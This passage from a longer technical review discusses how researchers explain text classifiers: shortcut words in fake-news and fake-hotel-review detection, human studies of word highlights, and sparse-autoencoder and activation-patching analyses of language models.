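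Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) make the case for retraining in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with a constant value. The accuracy of a network trained on normal photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a network trained on the altered ones reached 63.53%. Since the altered photographs still contained plenty of useful information, most of the first network's drop must have come from their being unlike the ones it was trained on. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) objects that the retrained network is a different model, so conclusions about it may not hold for the original.

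Both points are right, and the choice depends on whether the question is about the model or the data. Strange inputs are also less of a problem for a bag-of-words classifier. The average ISOT training article contained only 190 of the 50,000 features, so missing words are normal. A model like BERT uses word order, and a text full of gaps may be quite unlike anything in its training data.

### Testing on other topics

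If the words in a ranking reflect the task, the classifier should also work on articles about other subjects. Verma trained classifiers on Reuters' US politics articles and fake articles from three subjects, then tested them on Reuters' world news and fake articles from the other three subjects. In another test, Verma split the articles by date.

Fake articles made up 46.1% of the original test set but only 11.9% of the new one. With so few fake articles, even a modest rate of false alarms lowers precision a lot. This accounts for much of the fall in the best linear classifier's F1, from 0.9905 to 0.8067. Resampling the new test set to restore the original mix raised the F1 to 0.9427.

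Verma also reports average precision, which doesn't require a cut-off between real and fake. It is the mean of the precision at each fake article's position when the articles are sorted from highest to lowest fake score. If the fake articles rank first, second and fourth, average precision is (1 + 1 + 0.75) ÷ 3 = 0.917.

| Classifier | Random split | Split by date | Split by topic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
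| Logistic regression | 0.9985 | 0.9897 | 0.9018 |
| Best linear classifier | 0.9995 | 0.9964 | 0.9475 |
| DistilBERT | 1.0000 | 0.9999 | 0.8711 |

DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, was the best classifier on the random split and the worst on new topics. It lost 12.9 points, compared with 5.2 for the best linear classifier and 9.7 for the logistic regression used to make the word list. These losses depend partly on the share of fake articles, although Verma treats them as independent of it. A random ordering scores about 0.46 on the first test set and 0.12 on the third. But the split by date had almost the same share of fake articles as the split by topic (11.3%) and much higher scores, so the change in topic must explain most of the loss.

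At its normal cut-off, DistilBERT labelled about 77% of the Reuters world news articles fake, even though its F1 was 0.9995 on the validation articles, which came from the training topics. The drop in performance varied between training runs, but even the best of five runs had a lower average precision (0.9232) than the best linear classifier.

Verma concludes that DistilBERT, the larger model, exploited the shortcut more efficiently. That is plausible, but DistilBERT also saw punctuation and digits, which the linear classifiers did not. Verma argues that this richer input gave DistilBERT an advantage and so can't explain its worse result. I'm not convinced, because punctuation and digits can also reflect a publisher's style and may have provided extra shortcuts. The split is also imperfect, because the subject labels reflect website sections and collection times as well as topics.

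### Testing on other datasets

The hardest test used LIAR, a dataset of short political statements rated by the fact-checking website PolitiFact. Verma trained the classifiers on all the ISOT articles left after cleaning and tested them on 1,267 statements. The AUC was 0.54 for logistic regression, 0.56 for the best linear classifier and 0.57 for DistilBERT, compared with 0.5 for guessing. None of these classifiers was as accurate as labelling every statement real, which gives 56.35% accuracy.

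But LIAR is a hard test. Its statements average 18 words, against 415 for the ISOT articles, and would seldom contain a photo credit or a phrase like "said on Wednesday". Verma acknowledges that the result combines the effects of a change in source and a change in format. Such short texts may also contain few signs of whether they are true. Hasan, Roy and Nafis (2025), in *Generalization Gaps in Political Fake News Detection*, trained an SVM on LIAR itself and reached an accuracy of only 62.4%.

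Longer texts gave a similar result. Kishi, Arima and Iyatomi (2026), in *Fake News Detection Strategies under Dataset Bias*, trained BERT on ISOT and tested it on two other collections of full articles. Its macro F1 was 0.999 on ISOT, 0.354 on a dataset from Kaggle and 0.224 on FakeNewsNet. About a quarter of the articles in FakeNewsNet are fake, and BERT's accuracy there was 28.5%, close to the score for labelling everything fake. A classifier that labelled every article fake unless it came from Reuters would be expected to score like this. Kishi et al. don't mention removing the word "Reuters", so BERT may have relied on it.

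BERT did better on unfamiliar datasets after training on NELA-GT-2019, a collection of articles from 261 news sources, labeled by the reliability of their publisher. It scored 0.671 on the Kaggle dataset, 0.600 on FakeNewsNet and 0.961 on ISOT. With so many publishers, any one publisher's habits are less useful for predicting the label.

Even so, a classifier can memorise many publishers. On an earlier NELA collection, Zhou and colleagues found that a RoBERTa model was 96.94% accurate when the same outlets appeared in the training and test data, but 80.36% accurate on average when they did not. Researchers cannot run this test on ISOT because all its real articles come from one publisher. Verma suggests collecting true and false articles from the same outlet, for instance by including stories it later retracted. This would break the link between the label and words that only happen to occur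 with it, as the counterfactual edits to film reviews do.

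## Fake hotel reviews: function words as signal, and what people learn from the lists

In ISOT, the real and fake articles came from different publishers, so the top words could reflect house style. Hotel reviews allow a closer comparison, because researchers can commission false reviews of the same hotels that real guests have reviewed. Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011) did this for 20 popular Chicago hotels in *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*.

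Ott and colleagues collected 800 positive hotel reviews. They paid 400 crowd workers a dollar each to write one fake review. Each worker saw a hotel's name and website and had to pretend to work in its marketing department, for a boss who wanted a realistic review. The other 400 were five-star reviews from TripAdvisor. Ott and colleagues left out reviews by first-time reviewers, which they thought were more likely to be fake, and matched the two sets for length.

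Three students judged 160 of the reviews. The researchers also trained linear SVMs on 16 hotels and tested them on the other four, repeating this until they had tested all 20. One SVM used only the frequency of each part of speech. Another used LIWC, a program from psychology that sorts about 4,500 words into 80 categories, such as positive emotion and money.

| Judge or features | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
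| Three students | 53.1%, 56.9% and 61.9% |
| Parts of speech | 73.0% |
| LIWC categories | 76.8% |
| Single words | 88.4% |
| Single words and word pairs | 89.6% |
| Single words, word pairs and LIWC categories | 89.8% |

Only the best student did clearly better than guessing. The students were also too trusting, and one of them labelled fewer than 12% of the reviews fake. The most accurate SVM had these features among the 15 with the largest weights for each class:

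| Kind of feature | Genuine | Fake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Punctuation and symbols | hyphen, brackets, $, all punctuation combined | comma followed by "and" |
| Function words | on | my, I, while |
| Content words | location, floor, bathroom, small, helpful | Chicago, hotel, luxury, experience, Hilton, business, vacation, spa, husband |

### Why small words could give away an invented stay

Common preprocessing would remove "my", "I", "on", the brackets and the hyphens, but Ott and colleagues give reasons to keep them. According to a theory called reality monitoring, memories of real events contain more sensory and spatial detail than imagined ones. A guest remembers that the bathroom was small and which floor the room was on, while someone inventing a stay has to write about the reason for the trip and who came along instead. "On" fits this explanation because people use it to describe where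 things are. "$" may fit too, since a guest who paid the bill knows the price.

The part-of-speech classifier reached 73% without using the words themselves, which supports the idea that grammar matters. Possessive pronouns such as "my" were the strongest sign of a fake review, followed by superlative adjectives such as "best". Prepositions and conjunctions such as "and" were signs of a genuine one. These patterns mostly match known differences between imaginative and informative writing. Grammar also helps to identify types of web page.

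The explanation for "I" is weaker. Earlier studies had found that liars use "I" less, supposedly to distance themselves from the lie. Ott and colleagues found the opposite and suggest that the people writing fake reviews stressed their own presence to seem credible. That is plausible, but a theory that can explain either result doesn't predict much. The instructions may also have affected the result, since the workers had to write as if they were customers.

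The genuine reviewers had all posted on TripAdvisor before, while the fake reviewers were crowd workers doing a short paid job. Hyphens and brackets may simply be more common among practised reviewers. Testing on new hotels doesn't rule this out, because the same two groups wrote about every hotel.

In authorship attribution, the task of working out who wrote a text, function words are often the intended evidence. The classic case is *The Federalist*, 85 essays from 1787 and 1788 that argued for the US Constitution. Alexander Hamilton and James Madison both claimed to have written 12 of them. In *Inference and Disputed Authorship* (1964), the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace avoided words such as "war", whose frequency depends on an essay's topic. They relied mainly on function words such as "upon", which Hamilton used about three times per thousand words and Madison far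 less often. The evidence pointed to Madison for all 12 essays. A ranking of Hamilton's words headed by "upon" would therefore be useful for identifying his writing, although readers would learn nothing from it about his opinions.

Modern language models give broader reasons when they attribute a text to an author. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) sorted these explanations by topic. Writing style was among the most frequent topics for peer reviews of scientific papers, and tone and subject were among the most frequent for Reddit comments.

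Classifiers can detect the fake hotel reviews without function words, even if those words carry evidence. Qu, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, removed stopwords from an expanded set of 1,600 Chicago reviews that includes negative ones, and logistic regression still reached an average F1 of 0.88. As with ISOT, many words seem to carry overlapping evidence.

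### Why "Chicago" ranks first

"Chicago" is the top word for fake reviews, although every review in the collection is about a Chicago hotel. Ott and colleagues print two reviews of the same hotel that show how this can happen. The genuine one calls it "The James", while the fake one calls it "the James Chicago Hotel" and mentions the city three times in all.

*Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) explains that people who imagine a stay tend to name the city instead of specific places in it. This fits the results of Qu and colleagues, since the words they found for genuine reviews include "Michigan", "river" and "street". Qu and colleagues add that fake reviews often promote the hotel by giving its full name. The original task probably encouraged this, because it gave workers the hotel's name and asked them to write as marketers.

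"Chicago" would be a poor clue to fake reviews of hotels in other cities. A fake review of a Houston hotel would be more likely to repeat "Houston", and Lai and colleagues point out that "Chicago" could be a specific point of comparison in a review of a New York hotel. The word is therefore a shortcut, but fake reviewers' habit of repeating the name of the hotel's city may be more general.

To test this, Qu and colleagues took 30 words that ranked high in all ten of their training runs and prompted four language models to suggest habits that might explain them. One suggestion was that fake reviews use generic terms and prominent place or brand names. Another language model then scored how well each review fitted each of nine such descriptions. A classifier trained on these scores for Chicago hotels did better on reviews of hotels in Houston, New York and Los Angeles than one trained on single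 words.

They also added the descriptions to the prompts of the four language models, which then classified the Chicago reviews. Accuracy rose by two to five points, to between 60% and 70%. This is weaker evidence, because the 30 words came from the same reviews. Some of the descriptions look forced. The models grouped "us" with "reviews" and "helpful" as a sign that genuine reviewers want to provide useful information, but "us" is a function word that was probably missing from the stop list.

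### Teaching people the classifier's patterns

Classifiers detect fake hotel reviews far better than people do, so the classifiers' top words might help people learn to spot them. Lai and colleagues tested this with the 1,600 reviews and a linear SVM that was 86.3% accurate. They ran three experiments, each with 480 crowd workers, 80 per condition. Every participant labelled 20 reviews as genuine or fake and earned a small bonus for each correct answer.

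In the first experiment, all participants except a control group had a short tutorial, and nobody had help afterwards. Some read guidelines based on published findings about such classifiers, for example that fake reviews focus on things outside the hotel ("husband", "business", "vacation"). These guidelines were the closest thing to a global word list. Others practised on ten reviews in which the ten words with the largest weights were coloured, green for genuine and red for fake. A third group did both.

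Accuracy after the tutorials was about 60%, somewhat higher than in the control group. Lai and colleagues report effect sizes as eta squared:

η² = variation in accuracy between conditions ÷ total variation in accuracy

Here η² was 0.033, so the choice of tutorial accounted for about 3% of the differences between participants. Only two tutorials, the guidelines and the randomly chosen practice reviews, were significantly better than no tutorial, and they did not differ significantly from each other. Even so, 73.8% of the people who had a tutorial called it useful. In the group that had both guidelines and practice reviews, 90% did, although that group did not do significantly better than the control group.

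The second experiment gave everyone the combined tutorial and varied the help available during the test. Accuracy rose from about 60% to more than 70% when participants saw red and green words in each review, and η² across the conditions was 0.23. Adding the SVM's predicted label, a statement of its accuracy or the guidelines did not improve results significantly further. Highlighting the same words in a single colour did not help significantly.

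That last result suggests that people mostly used the colours to infer the SVM's answer. In one of the researchers' examples, seven of the ten marked words are red ("ask", "back", "be", "Chicago", "I", "my" and "will") and three are green ("on", "that" and "very"). A reader can count the colours and answer "fake" without knowing why the words matter. Marking the words in a single colour showed which ones were important but did not indicate the answer.

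In the third experiment, participants saw highlighted words during the test, with or without practice beforehand. The source of the highlights affected performance more (η² = 0.13) than practice did (η² = 0.049). People did best with the SVM's weights, worse with LIME scores for BERT and worst with BERT's attention weights, although BERT (90.9%) was more accurate than the SVM. The attention highlights had only one colour, which may explain much of their poor result.

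Interviews with 16 students help explain why the tutorials taught so little. All 12 who practised on highlighted reviews were confused about why particular words marked a review as genuine or fake, and seven resorted to memorising words or matching patterns. One recited, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive".

### A list for the whole model and highlights in single reviews

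Lai and colleagues measured whether people could spot fake reviews, while Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, asked whether people had learned how the classifier behaved. Their 173 crowd workers each spent about 90 minutes on 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews from the Chicago collection. For each review, they guessed the classifier's prediction and then had up to three minutes to edit the text to lower the classifier's confidence. They could reword the review but not change the experience it described. For example, they could change "My husband and I" to "We", but they could not add a complaint about the staff. After each edit, they saw the classifier's new prediction and confidence.

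Participants saw explanations only during training, and one test review followed every two training reviews. Each of the seven groups had about 25 people. Two groups worked with logistic regression and five with BERT.

To get word weights for BERT, the researchers trained a linear classifier to reproduce its predictions. They collected about 13,700 more hotel reviews and labeled them with BERT's predictions. The linear classifier's predictions matched BERT's on 88.2% of the reviews. One group of participants saw words highlighted according to the linear classifier's weights. Another saw the same highlights and a global list of the 20 top words for each class.

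| Explanation during training | Predictions reversed in training | Predictions reversed in test | Average fall in confidence in test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15.0% | 12.4% | 9.2 points |
| LIME highlights | 14.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 points |
| Integrated gradients highlights | 23.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 points |
| Highlights from the imitation | 32.2% | 21.3% | 14.9 points |
| Same highlights and global list | 40.6% | 31.6% | 23.6 points |

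Highlights from integrated gradients helped while people could see them, but the benefit almost disappeared in the test. Highlights from the imitation may have had a lasting effect. After adjustment for differences between sets of test reviews, they reduced confidence by 5.0 points more than no explanation did (95% confidence interval −0.7 to 10.7). When people also had the global list, the advantage was 14.3 points (interval 8.7 to 19.9).

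The list therefore seems to have added about nine points to the effect of the highlights. Arora and colleagues do not report a direct test of this difference, and no group saw the list without highlights. But people did remember some of the words. In the test, when they could no longer see the list, 18.2% of insertions and 17.3% of deletions involved words from it.

The benefit of highlights faded quickly in the logistic regression groups. Participants who saw the model's weights reversed 36.7% of predictions during training, compared with 8.2% for those who did not. In the test, the figures were 16.0% and 15.0%. The fall in confidence was 2.9 points larger with the weights, but the interval included zero. This difference is significant at the 5% level according to the paper's text, but only at the 10% level according to its table.

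None of the explanations made people significantly better at guessing the classifier's prediction. With BERT, they were right 57.1% of the time without explanations and 55.7% with the global list. This makes sense if the list taught them which label individual words count towards. Someone who knows that "luxury" counts towards fake can delete it and expect the review to score as less fake. To guess the label, they would have to add up the effects of perhaps a hundred words, most of which are not on the list.

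The editing results also suggest that BERT relied at least partly on words like those on the list, and that some of these words had little to do with the hotel. The list came from a different classifier, yet people who saw it could shift BERT's predictions without changing the stay described in the review.

### Explanations that people prefer

In some newer studies, people rate explanations instead of being tested on what they have learned. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) compared highlighted words with short written explanations of why a product review was fake or genuine in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*. Each of their 166 online participants saw both kinds for six reviews and compared them on a scale from −2 (highlights much better) to 2 (written explanation much better).

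| Quality | Average rating | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction | 1.33 | 1.27 |
| Ease of understanding | 1.31 | 1.29 |
| Trust | 1.22 | 1.19 |
| Help with the decision | 1.20 | 1.13 |
| Persuasiveness | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| Less mental effort | 0.83 | 0.66 |

Cohen's d is roughly the average rating divided by the standard deviation, and values above 0.8 usually count as large. The ratings were strongly correlated, at 0.99 for satisfaction and ease of understanding, so they probably reflect one general preference more than six separate advantages.

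People liked the written explanations, but the study did not measure whether the explanations helped them judge reviews more accurately. ChatGPT made its own classifications and wrote the explanations, while the highlights came from a different classifier. The researchers based ChatGPT's instructions on clues that ten people had mentioned in interviews, and asked it for a "convincing, trustworthy explanation". An explanation written to match people's expectations will seem sensible to them, but those expectations can be wrong. The interviewees tended to distrust long, detailed reviews, whereas Ott and colleagues found that concrete detail about the room was a sign of a genuine review. The two studies used different reviews, so each clue may hold for the reviews in its own study.

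People can also misjudge a system's accuracy. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) had people correct the list of words that a system treated as most relevant to a text's topic. Correcting the lists had no detectable effect on trust or perceived accuracy. Participants in every condition thought the system became more accurate over time, although its accuracy never changed.

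### Separate lists for each type of utterance

A global list may have little to do with the text someone is reading. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), experts who reviewed explanations of credit decisions complained that global explanations did not refer to the individual customer's case. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) try a compromise for text in *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues*. Their system detects chatbots that pose as customers in online service chats, and shows different top phrases depending on what the customer is doing.

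It relies on dialogue acts, which are labels for the purpose of an utterance, such as stating the number of travellers or the preferred area for a hotel. The lists are made in advance from the training conversations:

1. Match each part of an utterance to the dialogue act it expresses.
2. Score every token with an attribution method, and give each phrase the average score of its tokens.
3. For each dialogue act, put phrases that pushed the classifier towards "AI" in one collection and phrases that pushed it towards "human" in another.
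4. Compare the two collections using the log-odds formula with a prior that Monroe and colleagues applied to Senate speeches.
5. Weight the results by how often each phrase occurs, and keep the top phrases for each class.

For each new utterance, EMMM looks up the lists for the utterance's dialogue acts, adds up the scores of any phrase that appears on several lists, and displays the result as a word cloud.

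The formula therefore compares only phrases that influenced the classifier, not everything people and chatbots wrote. Frequency weighting then favours common phrases. If the weighting is a simple multiplication, a phrase with a log-odds score of 2 that occurs 100 times gets 200, while one with a score of 4 that occurs 10 times gets 40. The word cloud also merges overlapping phrases, so "I'm looking forward to" and "looking forward to it!" become one entry. The merged phrase can appear in the cloud even if it was never scored itself.

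In customers' descriptions of their travel needs, phrases such as "any options?" and "any recommendations?" counted towards AI, while "my wife" and "friends" counted towards human. In the hotel reviews, "my husband" was a sign of a fake. What a mention of a spouse indicates therefore depends on who wrote the texts and what they had been asked to do.

Yuan and colleagues tested the lists by removing up to 20 top phrases from utterances and measuring the effect on the classifier's predictions. They used a collection of conversations about hotels, another about travel, and two ranking formulas. Removing phrases from lists made separately for each dialogue act had a larger effect than removing phrases from one list per class. This held for every combination of collection, class and formula, and all the differences were statistically significant.

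Part of this advantage comes from coverage, as in the deletion test on toy reviews, because a list made from similar utterances is more likely to contain phrases that occur in the one being tested. These matches are still useful to someone reading a single message, but they don't show that the separate lists describe the classifier as a whole any better.

In the user survey, 13 people each looked at four utterances and chose between EMMM's report and a table of the top ten tokens and three dialogue acts with their scores. They preferred the report in 36 of 52 responses, or 69%. The share was 71% among people without prior knowledge of how AI models make decisions and 67% among the others, a difference far too small to mean anything with so few participants. The overall figure is also uncertain, because the 52 responses came from only 13 people.

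Besides a better word list, the report had full-sentence explanations of the scores and a summary of the dialogue acts. In one example, the table began with "?", "Any" and "St" (from "St. Louis"). The survey can't show how much the word cloud contributed to people's preference, or whether either format helped them recognise a chatbot.

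## Inside language models: concepts in place of words, and sentiment stored at punctuation

A ranking of tokens can put "?" first, as it did for one of the chatbot messages, and readers then have to guess why. The reason is hard to see partly because modern language models stop treating words as separate units after the first few steps.

BERT, GPT-2 and most other recent language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and turns each into a list of numbers called a vector. At first the vector depends only on the token and its position. Components called attention heads then add information from other positions, layer by layer. After several layers, the vector at "film" may record that the film was dull, and the vector at a comma may hold the gist of a whole clause.

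Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, watched this happen to negated words. They looked for a single direction that separates positive from negative vectors, for example by subtracting averages:

sentiment direction = average vector at positive adjectives − average vector at negative adjectives

A token's position along this direction gives a sentiment reading, which can change from layer to layer. In "Don't doubt it", the reading at "doubt" changes from negative to positive. Across 27 such examples in GPT-2, the reading flipped between the first and tenth layers in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on how the researchers found the direction. A list that pools every "doubt" in a collection therefore mixes uses with opposite readings in the model.

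### Sparse autoencoders

If words are a poor unit, an alternative is to look for patterns that recur in the vectors themselves. Researchers often call these patterns concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that finds them by rebuilding each vector from a few building blocks. An encoder turns the vector h into a longer list of numbers z, most of them zero, and a decoder turns z back into an approximation of h:

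z = σ(W_enc × h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec × z + b_dec

Training adjusts the weights W and biases b to keep this loss small:

loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ × sum of |z_j|

The function σ usually turns negative values into zeros. Each number z_j is an SAE feature, and the matching column of W_dec is the direction it adds to the vector. The second part of the loss is the sparsity penalty. With λ at 0.1, two features at 2 and 0.5 add 0.25 to the loss, while ten features at 1 add 1.0, so training favours the shorter description if both rebuild the vector equally well. A variant called TopK drops the penalty, keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero.

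This training uses no class labels, so linking a feature to a class takes another step. Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, compare average activations:

class score = feature's mean value in texts of the class ÷ its mean value in all texts

If a feature averages 0.6 in sports articles and 0.1 in each of three other classes of the same size, its overall mean is 0.225. Its class score is 2.7 for sports and 0.4 for the others, so it becomes a sports feature. Like the word counts in a distinctiveness ranking, this score measures association with the class, not effect on the prediction.

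### ClassifSAE

An ordinary SAE tries to rebuild everything in a vector, including much that has no bearing on the label. Le Bail and colleagues designed ClassifSAE to gather the relevant information in a small set of reserved features. It uses one vector per text, taken in GPT-style models from the position just before the label, where the model has already combined information from the whole text. Training minimises a sum of three losses:

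total = 0.01 × reconstruction loss + 1 × classification loss + 0.01 × activation-rate penalty

The reconstruction loss is the squared error of a TopK autoencoder, divided by how much the vectors vary. The classification loss measures how well a linear classifier, given only the reserved features, reproduces the language model's label, even where that label is wrong. The features therefore reflect the model's decisions more than the correct answers. The penalty discourages features that are active in more than 10% of texts. In a training batch of 500, a feature's 50 strongest activations add nothing to the loss, but any further ones increase it.

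Le Bail and colleagues compared five methods on seven language models and four datasets: AG News, IMDb, and two collections of tweets labelled for sentiment or offensive language. Each method had to find 20 concepts. The table shows their results averaged over the seven models.

| Method | Same label after rebuilding the vector | Labels changed by deleting one concept | Similarity of a concept's texts | Texts that activate a concept |
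| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ICA | 98.2% | 3.1% | 0.02 | 100% |
| ConceptSHAP | 94.8% | 3.4% | 0.28 | 32% |
| HI-Concept | 99.2% | 21.0% | 0.12 | 51% |
| Plain SAE | 94.9% | 6.9% | 0.19 | 30% |
| ClassifSAE | 96.9% | 13.4% | 0.41 | 9% |

ICA separates the vectors into statistically independent components. ConceptSHAP looks for concepts that are sufficient to recover the model's predictions, and HI-Concept also rewards concepts whose removal changes those predictions. HI-Concept therefore has an advantage in the third column, which counts only texts that activate the deleted concept. ClassifSAE comes second in that column and has the most coherent concepts. It was also much faster than HI-Concept, taking 14 minutes instead of 84 for the largest model on AG News.

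The similarity scores come from a separate model that compares the texts activating the same concept. Le Bail and colleagues write that ClassifSAE scored higher for every pair of model and dataset, but in their own IMDb results the plain SAE scored higher with three of the seven models. All the IMDb scores lay between 0.29 and 0.32. The measure may suit topics better than opinions, because two reviews that share the concept "faint praise" can describe very different films. All the results come from a single random seed.

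In the researchers' most instructive example, their classifier mislabelled an AG News article about Lithuania beating the United States 94–90 in Olympic basketball as World. Two of the three active ClassifSAE features belonged to Sports, but the third, which was strongly active, belonged to World. Integrated gradients traced the third feature mainly to "(AFP) AFP", the tag of the news agency Agence France-Presse. The tag is a shortcut, like "Reuters" in the fake news dataset, and probably appears in many World articles.

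This explanation is more informative than a list of highlighted words because it shows which parts of the text support each of the two competing classes. It is still a hypothesis, since "Lithuania" and "United States" could also have pushed the article towards World. Deleting the tag and running the classifier again would test it.

### What SAEfarer shows for one feature

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can produce thousands of features, too many to read. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) describes SAEfarer, a tool that helps people choose which features to inspect. The paper's example is a BERT classifier for AG News. The SAE turns each token's 768 numbers into 6,144 features, of which only eight can be active at once.

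The tool ranks features by their confusion matrices, tables of predicted against true labels. Each matrix covers only the articles that activate the feature. To investigate why the classifier mistakes technology stories for business stories, a user selects "Business" as the prediction and "Sci/Tech" as the truth. If 200 articles activate a feature and the classifier makes this mistake on 30 of them, the feature scores 15%. A rare feature can rank first by this percentage, for the same reason that averaged LIME scores favour rare words, so the tool also shows how often each feature is active.

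For a single feature, SAEfarer displays:

- snippets from the articles that activate it most, with the strength marked under each token;
- a box where the user can type a new text and see whether the feature responds;
- the confusion matrix for the articles that activate it;
- a heatmap of the average predicted probability of each class at different activation strengths.

One feature responds to match statistics. Nearly all the articles that activate it are sports articles that the classifier labels correctly, and the predicted probability of Sports is high however strongly the feature activates. Other features respond to Nintendo consoles, hostages or the mood of financial markets. A feature can group related words such as "fears", "worries" and "optimism", which a word list would place at different ranks.

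The top snippets can make a feature look more specific than it is. One feature's strongest activations all concern the Space Shuttle, but weaker ones include "shuttled" in a story unrelated to space. Another feature activates strongly on nuclear weapons and weakly on troops and threats in general. Kerrigan and colleagues point out that their rankings count strong and weak activations equally and show only correlations with the predictions.

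Five doctoral students tried the tool and generally liked it, but they wanted to see whole articles instead of snippets. Some features had high error rates on stories that could reasonably belong to either class, and a snippet was too short to show whether the classifier or the label was wrong. One participant thought that the SAE's quality would limit the tool.

### Vague names for concepts

Unlike words, concepts need to be named before people can read them. *INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library of the same name that can do this automatically. In one example, the library finds 20 concepts for each AG News class, ranks them by how steeply the classifier's output changes with them, and has a language model write the labels. The example finds the concepts with Semi-NMF, which splits vectors into weighted sums of concept directions, but the library also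 supports SAEs.

Some of the labels are specific, such as one for Sci/Tech that mentions environmental impacts, species and conservation. But one for World is "Recurring topics and formal reporting language", which could describe almost any article in the dataset, and one for Business combines a "topical focus" with an "authoritative tone". In a second example, which uses single tokens, the first ten labels include "Entity Names", "Named Entity Indicators" and "Entity References", which are hard to tell apart.

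Poché and colleagues admit that such labels depend heavily on the prompt. They add that an uninterpretable concept can come from a bad model, a bad set of concepts or a bad label, and that there is no good way to tell which. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, recommend treating a label as a prediction of which unseen texts will activate the feature and which near misses will not. The label "formal reporting language" would fail this test on news articles because it fits almost all of them.

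### Do SAE features beat simpler methods?

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that if sparse autoencoders (SAEs) recover the concepts a model uses, classifiers built on SAE features should have an advantage. They tested this on 113 two-class datasets with vectors from Gemma 2, a Google language model. They compared logistic regression on a small selection of SAE features with five standard methods applied to the vectors themselves.

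For each dataset, they used validation data to choose the best method, both with and without the SAE as an option. The SAE was chosen on 14 datasets, but including it slightly lowered the average test score. It also brought no overall gain when there were few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. Some features were narrower than their names suggested. A feature for "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French ones.

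The choice of baseline may help explain why an earlier study reported an advantage for SAEs. When every method in the comparison used only the vector at the end of the text, SAEs won on 2.2% of datasets. They won on 19.6% when they could use each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, but on only 8.7% when the other methods could also use the whole text.

These results are a good reason not to choose SAEs for accuracy alone, but they matter less when the goal is to explain an existing classifier. Logistic regression on the vectors finds one direction for a label, while an SAE can divide that direction into several concepts. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a reusable set of features can support exploration beyond any single prediction task. They also warn that a feature can predict sentiment, or even be useful for changing it, without being part of how the model itself determines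 sentiment, so even good accuracy would not show whether the model uses the feature.

Exploring the SAE's features did reveal problems in two datasets. A feature for ungrammatical text conflicted with many labels in a grammar dataset, and most of the sentences where they conflicted were ungrammatical. Another feature, which responds mainly to full stops, separated ChatGPT's texts from human ones with an AUC of 0.82. The AI texts in that dataset tended to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. Kantamneni and colleagues found that ordinary logistic regression could expose both problems, so the SAE was convenient but not essential.

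### Sentiment at commas

The full stop at the end of the ChatGPT texts was a shortcut in the data. Punctuation can also matter because of what a model stores there, and Tigges and colleagues found signs of such storage in a simple prompt. The prompt described a film with an adjective such as "horrible", then a verb such as "hated", and ended with "This movie is" for GPT-2 to complete. Some attention heads read the adjective and the verb directly. Others first copied their sentiment to the last "movie", and later heads read it from there.

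The researchers then gave a larger model, Pythia-2.8b, short stories about two people. One loves parties and the other hates them, both receive an invitation to a gala, and the text breaks off before saying how one of them feels. The test measure was the difference between the model's scores for "excited" and "nervous". To find where the model kept each person's preference, they used activation patching:

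1. Run the model on a version in which the preferences are reversed, and record its internal values.
2. Run the original story, but replace the values at selected positions with the recorded ones.
3. Measure how much the difference between the two scores shrinks.

They also fixed which positions each attention head read from, so that the model could not simply turn to other positions.

| Values replaced | Change in score difference |
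| --- | --- |
| Whole phrase, such as "John hates parties," with its comma | −75% |
| The words only | −38% |
| The commas only | −37% |

The commas mattered about as much as the words that expressed the preference. In a version with full stops, the stops had 0.29 times the effect of the phrases when the story continued immediately, and 1.15 times when 22 irrelevant tokens followed each phrase. The model seems to rely more on the summaries stored at punctuation when the original words are further back.

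For a test on real text, they used sentences from film reviews. They kept sentences that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Then they removed the sentiment direction from the vectors. In its simplest form, with a direction d of length 1, this means:

new vector = old vector − (old vector · d) × d

Removing the sentiment direction at every token and layer lowered accuracy to 62%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost 38 of its 50 points above chance, or 76%. Removing the direction only at the commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, or 36% of the margin above chance. Removing random directions changed the results by less than 1%. Replacing the entire vector at each comma with an average comma vector lowered accuracy by 19 points, only one more than removing the sentiment direction there. So for this task, the model probably used the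 commas mostly for sentiment.

The 36% figure applies only to sentences with commas, and would be lower for film reviews in general. The comparison with random directions shows that this direction matters, but it does not show that commas matter more than an equal number of ordinary words. Sentiment may also involve more than one direction. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that tone and intended audience could affect how a model represents sentiment.

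### Removing punctuation and stopwords

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, measured how much of the preceding text each token's vectors contain. They trained a copy of the language model to reconstruct everything before a token from that token's vectors alone, and scored the result:

context score = −log(probability of the true preceding text, given the token's vectors)

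A low score means the earlier text is easy to recover. In Wikipedia articles, determiners such as "the" and punctuation marks had the lowest scores in every model tested, while nouns had some of the highest. The score does not measure whether the model uses all of this recoverable information.

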